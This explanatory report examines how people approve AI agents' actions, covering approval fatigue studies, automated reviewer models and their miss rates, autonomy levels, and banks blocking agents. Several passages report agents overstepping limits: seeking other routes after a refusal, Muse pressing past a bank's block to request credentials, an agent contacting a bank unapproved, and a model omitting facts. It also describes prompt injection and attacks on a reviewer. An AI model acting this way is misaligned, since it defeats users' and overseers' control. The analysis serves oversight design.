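To buy a printer, an agent first writes out the action it proposes. The software around the model holds that action and shows the user a summary. If she approves, the software carries it out; otherwise it reports the refusal to the model, which chooses another step. Some systems give the user more options. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, also lets her take back control and change the details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

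The software has to make the agent wait for approval, because a model can lose a typed instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue's agent did. The approval also has to come from a person. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that a confirmation is useless if the agent can click the approve button itself, which an agent that controls a browser might be able to do. For riskier requests, the article recommends a check the agent can't pass, such as a fingerprint.

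Even a refusal may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, notes that agents are built to look for another route when someone denies them permission. A user who refuses a purchase may therefore need to say whether she objects to the shop, the price or buying the item at all.

Developers commonly offer three settings for each kind of action. In Claude's connections to other services, Anthropic calls them "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A company can let Claude search and summarize email, for example, but block it from sending any. An owner whose agent buys groceries might always allow searching, require approval for orders and block changes to the delivery address.

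The developer Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a short note on these settings, that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when Claude is in auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anyone relying on that setting therefore needs to know which mode is on. In Anthropic's browser extension, Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete files in any mode, even if the user would approve, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

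### What the person needs to see

If an agent asks only "Continue?", the user has nothing to judge. A useful request for the printer might read: "Pay $149 to Northside Office for one printer, delivered to your home. You can return it within 30 days. You asked for a printer that prints on both sides, for under $150." This includes the payee, the amount, whether the purchase can be undone, and the instruction it is meant to serve.

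An approval should cover only the purchase it was given for. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky argues that a change like this should cancel the approval, and that approvals should expire even if nothing changes, perhaps after five minutes.

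Many requests fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and finds that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. These requests typically showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to improve approval requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

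Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
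| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best request, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests were bad, so they were probably more alert than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

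The version that stated the consequence took its facts from a separate record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. This matters because an agent that has followed a stranger's instructions may repeat the stranger's explanation. An agent may also leave out important facts, as the OpenAI model did with its borrowed tokens. A shop's signed basket or a bank's record of the payee is better evidence than the agent's summary of either.

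### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. That figure dates from around March 2026, when Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative to approving every action (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

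A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. To find out whether reviewers notice harmful requests, someone has to plant some among the real ones.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

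This decline is consistent with fatigue, but even the fresh testers approved the dangerous command about five times in six, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so someone whose own savings were at stake might well do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with its automated check.

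Many users stop answering requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a steady accumulation of trust. But the software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Usage figures can't show which explanation is right, because users who trust the agent and users who are tired of reviewing its requests both turn on automatic approval.

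People did much the same before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research by Böhme and Köpsell that found people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they look like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt that offers some hope, because it showed that the effectiveness of security warnings depends strongly on their design.

### One harmful action among 100 requests, or among five

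Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, one of which is harmful. If it asks its owner to approve all 100, assume she clicks through quickly and has a 10% chance of catching the harmful one. If it asks about only five, including the harmful one, assume she reads them properly and has a 60% chance. Over 30 days, 27 harmful actions would get through on average with 100 requests a day, and 12 with five.

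Both percentages are assumptions, but plausible ones. Anthropic's testers caught between 5% and 17% of dangerous commands, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 67.5% when they saw the instruction and the log. Asking less often also saves time. Reviewing 100 requests at 16 seconds each takes 27 minutes, while reviewing five at 39 seconds each takes just over three.

The example assumes the harmful action is one of the five. In practice, software has to choose which actions to ask about, and it will miss some harmful ones, which then go ahead unseen. If *q* is the share of harmful actions that the software includes, the owner stops *q* × 60% of them. Five requests therefore stop more harmful actions than 100 requests only if *q* is greater than 10% / 60%, or about 17%.

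| Chance of catching it among 100 requests | Chance of catching it among five | Share of harmful actions the five must include to protect more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | More than 17% |
| 5% | 17% | More than 29% |
| 50% | 60% | More than 83% |

The middle row uses the results from Anthropic's testers, and even there a fairly crude filter would be enough. The bottom row describes an owner who stays careful all day. If she has the time, she should let the agent ask about everything unless the filter is very good.

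Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 coding actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20% reliability. Asking about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. Turan assumed this decline in attention and didn't measure it in people, so the results show what would happen if reviewers tired this way.

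An experiment with real people found no benefit from using a model to filter approval requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of email, travel and small purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of this overreach. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked the person about the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach. Although this filter was close to ideal, people in that group blocked only 54% of the overreach.

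A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They answered about 11 requests each on average and blocked only 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. People who were asked about everything approved only 40% of the overreach. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish this.

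Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. About a third of the people who approved every action agreed to add $12 travel insurance, and some of them may have wanted it. The groups were also small, and Yan separately recruited some of the people who set rules, rather than assigning everyone at random.

The results are consistent if fatigue takes time to set in. Yan's participants spent little more than two minutes answering 18 requests, so cutting the number to 10 could prevent little fatigue. A programmer who answers hundreds of requests a day has much more to gain from fewer requests. For someone whose agent asks twice a week, clearer requests will probably help more than fewer requests.

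### Thresholds

The simplest way to have agents ask less often is to require approval only for payments above a certain amount, or only for actions that nobody can undo. In its February study, Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would need approval for about eight actions in every 1,000. But Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and almost half of all the actions studied were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that sends email and pays bills would have to ask more often.

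Companies already apply thresholds to payments. Executives interviewed for PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* said that payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when an employee steps in. The interviews are evidence of what companies find practical, but they don't measure how many bad payments the thresholds stop.

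A price threshold misses small purchases. With a $50 threshold, the agent in Yan's experiment could have bought both the travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass without asking. A price threshold also wouldn't have stopped the raw invoices from going to the auditor, because sending a file costs nothing. A threshold based on consequences covers more, but the software has to identify those consequences. When Yan had a model classify tools by their names and descriptions, a rule blocking one kind of action would have missed 14% of the tools it should have covered.

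### Delays

Another option is to let the agent schedule an action and give its owner time to cancel. If an agent scheduled every payment to a new payee for the next day, its owner could check them all in one list. Several payments to the same stranger would stand out more on a list than in separate requests hours apart.

The weakness of delaying payments is that a scheduled payment goes through if nobody cancels it, whereas an unanswered approval request stops the payment. Suppose an owner checks the list of scheduled payments on nine days out of ten and catches 60% of the bad ones when she does. She would stop 54% of them, and none during a two-week vacation without her phone. Yan, Hossain and colleagues, and Anthropic all tested decisions made before an action, so the case for delays rests on this kind of reasoning and not on trials with agents.

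A delay is also useless when the action can't wait, as with buying concert tickets that sell out in minutes. It suits payments to new payees, large transfers and bulk deletions, which can usually wait a day.

### A second model as reviewer

In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they happen. This reviewer sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and hides the web pages and files the agent has read because they might contain a stranger's instructions. When Anthropic included the hidden material in tests, the reviewer was worse at spotting overreach.

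In Anthropic's first published results, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A shopping agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out my subscriptions" as permission to cancel them all.

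The automated reviewer did far better than people in the experiment with planted commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053 (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. For routine commands, a bored person added almost nothing to the automated check. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike buying a slightly overpriced printer or an unwanted subscription.

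Deliberate attacks are harder to catch. The reviewer initially missed 12% of the artificial attacks, and it still missed 7% after Apollo Research attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it.

The coding tool Cursor uses a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that only about 7% of chats involve an interruption. These figures show that the system is convenient, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it misses.

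Both companies have a commercial interest here, because the agents they sell are more useful when they can work longer without stopping. Still, Anthropic concedes that its reviewer does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high. Anthropic also advises users of its browser extension to supervise it closely, or go back to approving each action, when it handles money or sends messages in their name.

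A company that uses human reviewers can check whether they are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, the researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi would also have people give their reasons before approving, though not for every minor decision. Both ideas make more sense for an accounts department than for a family ordering groceries.

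### Does approval defeat the purpose?

People use agents to avoid chores, and constantly approving their actions is another one. Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, says he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He often runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when necessary. But he reviews each item himself when his agent's work affects other teams.

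His complaint is a strong argument against approving every step but a weak one against approving the final purchase. If an agent spends 40 minutes comparing printers and its owner spends 30 seconds approving the order, she still saves nearly all the time. At that point she also knows more about what she is getting than at any earlier step, and she can still back out for free.

People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. They probably reject many of those plans out of preference rather than concern about danger, but the rejections still suggest that people read plans. An owner who approves "one printer, from one of these three shops, for under $150" has already answered most of the later questions.

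Experienced users don't give up supervision entirely. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. The increase is probably partly because people who no longer approve each step have to interrupt when they want a change. Interrupting works well for a long task going in the wrong direction, but not for a payment or deletion that takes seconds.

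The objection is strongest when nobody is available to answer. An agent that finds a cheap flight at 3 a.m. and waits until morning may lose it. The owner can approve the airline, the dates and a maximum price before going to bed, or accept that the agent will sometimes miss a bargain.

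## How much autonomy to allow: the positions and a way to decide

An owner who tells her agent to buy a cheap flight overnight accepts some risk to save herself some trouble. People disagree about how much risk anyone should accept. Some researchers would rule out the most autonomous agents, while some users let theirs do nearly anything. In the autumn of 2026, the largest US banks and the companies that make agents came into dispute over this question.

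### Five levels of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks programs on five levels by how much a language model controls. The table applies these levels to shopping.

| Level | What the model controls | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarize reviews |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Pass a question to sales or to returns |
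| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Search a shop for two-sided printers |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Search, compare and order |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Write a program to order from a shop that its tools can't reach |

Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level. They argue that people give up more control with each step up in autonomy, and that errors compound as control is lost. An agent that is free to write and run any code might also override the controls meant to stop it. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

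They based this view on a review of products and earlier research, not an experiment, and they accept that more autonomy also makes agents more useful. People still build such agents despite the warning. An OpenClaw agent that writes and runs code on its owner's computer is already at or near the top level of autonomy.

The ranking also leaves out how much money the agent can reach. A multi-step agent with a full bank login could lose $40,000 without writing any code, while a fully autonomous one on an isolated computer with no credentials might waste only its running costs. But Mitchell and colleagues have a good reason to single out code, because an agent that can write its own programs may get around a limit set on its own computer. This is another reason to prefer limits that a bank or shop enforces.

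### The master key

Meredith Whittaker, president of the private messaging service Signal, worries most about the access that agents need. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she described an agent that needs the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages to book a restaurant and tell the user's friends. She compared the deepest access to "the master key to your house" and warned that an attacker who gets in at one point can move on to something more sensitive. An agent that reads Signal messages also reads what the user's friends wrote, and those friends may never have agreed to that.

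According to Digital Watch's summary, she objects mainly to how companies build agents. She wants app makers to be able to keep agents out, and companies to open their software to security researchers. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, took a similar view in November 2026. It argued that agents shouldn't yet have access to financial accounts, because one successful prompt injection could empty an account. It called models' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough," according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

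Neither Whittaker nor the institute gives a test for when the design has improved enough. Their position also rules out less than it seems to. The user in Whittaker's example could let the agent find a table, then pay with a single-use card and message her friends herself. This would take her another minute, and the agent wouldn't need access to her contacts or messages.

### Read-only first

Others want access to grow in steps. David Sacks, a technology investor described as the White House AI czar in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, thinks banks could start by letting agents read accounts but not change them. In a post quoted by The Blaze (2026), he called read-only access "a sensible interim step" and said full write access with the user's password was "a different risk category".

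Security experts tend to describe the later steps by the controls they would require. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told Scripps News that an AI that handles your money needs clear limits, a way to stop it and a record of what it did. Theo Wasserberg of the financial technology company Embat points out in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) that businesses already let people act on their accounts under similar conditions. The businesses set limits, require two people to approve a payment and record who authorized what.

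Some companies already allow agents limited autonomy. Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals (Hong 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). The US broker Robinhood offers agents their own accounts with separate funds, set limits and an off switch (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*), though the customer bears the risk.

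Reading an account can cause harm, since a thief who learns whom a customer pays, and how much, can write a much more convincing fake bill. The proposal also needs a way to decide when to take the next step. Sacks says only that people should approach write access carefully.

### The case for wide autonomy

Few people argue publicly that agents should have unrestricted access to a person's main bank account. Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, comes fairly close in Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. He says people already want agents to shop for them and "the technology to do it safely is built". He thinks banks can delay this for a year or two but can't stop people from using agents to spend their own money.

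The experiments with strangers and approval requests don't support his confidence about safety. A better argument is that supervision takes time and effort. In The Straits Times article *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*, Grant Lee, a software engineer in Singapore, said "it's not practical to be babysitting an AI agent at all times". He is happy to let agents write code and do research on their own, but he doesn't let them shop because he doesn't trust them with actions he can't reverse. By contrast, the owner of Lobstar Wilde let his agent do anything with $50,000.

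People also lose money by not acting. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to figures from the economist Torsten Slok in National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. A household that left $8,000 in checking would miss out on roughly $260 to $390 a year. An agent would help owners who never move the money themselves, and since moving it once requires only one approval, they could get nearly all of this benefit without letting the agent make transfers on its own.

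### Agents in customers' accounts

Muse's users can connect their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. On October 13, 2026, an analyst asked JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about the risk from agents. He said the bank wouldn't let in "just any outside agent" and added, "You don't want rogue agents." JPMorgan confirmed that it blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials. Agents can still read some data through companies such as Plaid.

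In a later speech in Chicago, Dimon said that customers have to give an agent their bank code before it can make payments for them. This is true of an agent that logs in to the bank, but not of one that pays with a single-use card.

Citi said on October 16 that it didn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. The same day Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said his company was blocking them too. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, he put the attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, which is very few for such a large company.

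On October 22, nine days after Dimon's remark, Axios reported that large banks had detected agents in customers' accounts and that some appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Madison Mills, a reporter at Axios, told CBS News that in many cases customers had just handed over a username and password. In one example, an agent called a bank with a complaint without the user's approval. Mills said the agents were largely following instructions and weren't hacking or draining accounts.

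The report didn't establish that anyone had lost money, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the detections. Axios's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank told Axios that it hadn't seen any rogue ones on its platforms.

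Much of the confusion comes from the word "unauthorized", which can mean either that the bank didn't allow the agent to log in or that the customer didn't want what the agent did. Banks can sometimes detect logins they didn't allow, but they can't establish what the customer wanted because they can't see what the customer told the agent. The report is therefore good evidence that customers were breaking their banks' rules, but weak evidence of how often agents disobeyed their owners.

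Sacks replied that most of the activity Axios described involved customers sharing their credentials, and that this was "in no way" a cyberattack. He wanted banks to support such agents and cited American Express, which lets Muse users connect their accounts and later limit or withdraw the agent's access.

The banks' policies differed more on cards. By mid-November, customers could let agents use cards from Bank of America, Citi and Capital One, even though all three had restricted access to deposit accounts. JPMorgan was also blocking agents that used its customers' card details. In the article that Mint carried, some payment executives told the Wall Street Journal, without giving figures, that agents' purchases were already leading to more returns and fraud, including orders from fake shops that never delivered.

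Several banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do, and JPMorgan's new terms take effect on January 1, 2027. Around the end of November, The Straits Times reported that the Singaporean bank OCBC had also blocked agents. When the newspaper told Muse to open an OCBC account, the bank's site denied it access. Muse kept trying without further prompting, reached the login page and asked the user for her credentials. Dots was released more widely in December, so more people were getting agents while banks were still working out how to block them.

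### Who gains from keeping agents out

Banks earn money by lending out deposits on which they pay almost no interest, so they lose money when an agent moves idle cash to an account that pays more. National Law Review cites an estimate of $47 billion a year. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) reports McKinsey's estimate that banks could lose up to $170 billion if they don't adapt.

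JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. An outside agent could do much the same job, but JPMorgan blocks such agents from customers' accounts. The bank had also moved to charge companies such as Plaid for customers' data.

Agent developers have an equally strong interest in gaining access. "It's a land grab right now," said Farooq Malik, whose company, Rain, sells payment systems for agents. Meta wouldn't tell Fortune whether Muse could still help with people's finances if more banks blocked it. Instead, the company pointed to Poppy, a standard it is developing so that agents can identify themselves to companies. Poppy would help banks tell agents from customers, but it wouldn't show whether an agent was doing what the customer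 wanted.

The banks' security concerns may still be real despite these interests. Banks have also tightened controls on agents they built themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in La Opinión's *Los bancos empiezan a cerrarles la puerta a los agentes*. They limit how long these agents can run and have added emergency shutdowns, which they wouldn't need if they only wanted to exclude rivals. A better test of their motives will be whether they allow an outside agent that accepts the same limits as their own. If they refuse, security will be a less convincing explanation.

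### A $20 reorder and a $20,000 transfer

An owner can decide how much autonomy to allow before the banks and developers settle the question. She can leave an action unsupervised if the chance of a harmful error, multiplied by the loss that supervision would prevent, is less than the cost of supervising it.

Suppose her agent has two tasks, reordering coffee for $20 and transferring $20,000 to a builder. Assume that a harmful error would lose the whole sum, that checking catches 60% of such errors, and that her time is worth $20 an hour. In this example, which uses invented error rates, the agent is ten times as reliable with the transfer as with the coffee.

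| | $20 reorder | $20,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss that checking would prevent if there is an error | $12 | $12,000 |
| Average loss prevented per action | $0.12 | $12 |
| Cost of checking | $0.17 (30 seconds) | $3.33 (10 minutes) |
| Checking is worthwhile if errors are more common than | 1 in 72 | 1 in 3,600 |

She should let the agent reorder the coffee but check the transfer herself. The last row is the most useful, because she can apply it without knowing the exact error rate. She only has to judge whether the agent gets more than one reorder in 72 badly wrong.

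The rule also accounts for Lee's point about reversibility. If the coffee shop takes returns, the loss is much smaller than $20. Muse's purchase protection could reduce it further. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that this protection covers up to $1,000 per claim. Even if it applied to bank transfers, it would leave $19,000 of the builder's money uncovered.

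The calculation has to include everything the agent could do with its access. If it pays for the coffee with a login to an account holding $40,000, even a 1 in 100,000 chance that it empties the account adds 24 cents to the average loss that checking every payment would prevent, which is more than the 17 cents a check costs. Using a $20 card instead removes this extra risk.

An average also treats losing $20,000 once as no worse than losing $20 a thousand times. A family whose home deposit is at risk should be stricter than the table suggests. In TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, columnist Eric Hal Schwartz would want an agent to ask before every transfer, though he doesn't want banks to ban agents. Asking first makes sense for paying the builder, but would waste time when the agent is buying coffee.

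### When an attacker chooses the moment

The error rates in the table are averages over ordinary days, and the risk is higher when a thief targets a particular payment. For example, a thief who knows that the builder's bill is due might email the agent a copy with a different account number. If this trick works 5% of the time, checking that transfer prevents an average loss of $600 instead of $12.

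Attackers can also exploit the rule. If many owners let agents spend up to $20 unsupervised, a fake shop can charge $19. Attackers can automate their work too: Hong describes a research note about criminals who allegedly used three agents to break into at least 27 organizations and take more than 600,000 credit card records. A cap on the weekly total also helps here, and an owner should check any payment to someone new, even if the agent rarely makes errors.

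### A million agents and one bank

The rule also fails when many agents do the same thing at once, because it counts only the owner's costs. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone on the same day. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw $100 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in two days, and the bank failed.

Suppose a bank has a million customers with agents, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of moving its owner's savings elsewhere. If the agents decide independently, about 1,000 customers leave each day, and the bank can plan for that. If all the agents run on the same model and react alike, nobody leaves on 999 days out of 1,000, and all million customers leave on the other day. The average number of customers leaving per day is the same in both cases, but the bank can't survive losing them all at once.

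Each owner might benefit from letting her agent act, since she would get a better rate or withdraw her money early. The harm falls on the bank, on customers who were slower to leave, and on anyone who depends on its loans. Federal insurance covers deposits up to $250,000, so most households have little reason to panic. But insurance doesn't stop agents from looking for higher rates, and that search could start a run on a healthy bank. An update that changed how a popular model responds to interest rates could have the same effect.

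US banking law is poorly prepared for AI agents that move deposits. The law has long dealt with deposit brokers, who place other people's money with banks, by restricting the banks that accept such deposits. It gives regulators no power over the brokers or the depositors, and a bank may not know that an agent made a transfer. At a Senate hearing in November, Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, what should happen if agents caused a run. She spoke mostly about the opportunities that AI offers banks.

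A bank run started by agents is only hypothetical. Silicon Valley Bank's customers started a run without them, and real agents differ in their instructions and in how much they can transfer. Keeping agents from moving money would reduce the risk of a run, but it would also protect banks that pay 0.1% interest from losing customers to banks that pay more. A short delay on large transfers by agents would give a bank time to respond and still let customers move their savings.

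### What a good record can justify

Wasserberg expects agents to earn trust "step by step", and a good record is useful evidence. By the same reasoning as with overreach, an owner who has seen 216 good reorders in a row can be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than one in 72 badly wrong, so checking further reorders isn't worth her time.

At one reorder a week, however, this takes just over four years. By then, at the pace of releases Patel describes, the agent may have run on a dozen different models. Unlike a new employee who has earned some trust, an agent can change overnight with an update. The new model may well be better on average but still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Naresh Raheja, a specialist in AI risk, told Reuters that agents can also behave after launch in ways that testing didn't reveal.

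A record of good transfers is even less useful for larger sums. By the same calculation, the owner would need about 10,800 good transfers before she could stop checking payments of $20,000, and no household makes that many. Good coffee orders can't count toward that total, because they go to a shop the agent has used before and thieves have much less reason to interfere with them.

Developers see far more tasks than any single owner. If they published each model's rate of harmful errors by type of task and size of payment, owners wouldn't have to reassess their agents from scratch after every update. But developers would have to find the errors first, and OpenAI was slow to notice that its model had borrowed tokens.

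Until then, an owner can go back to approving purchases for a while after an update. Ten supervised reorders have an 89% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in five, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that occurs one time in 100. So even if all ten go well, she has no reason to raise the spending limit.
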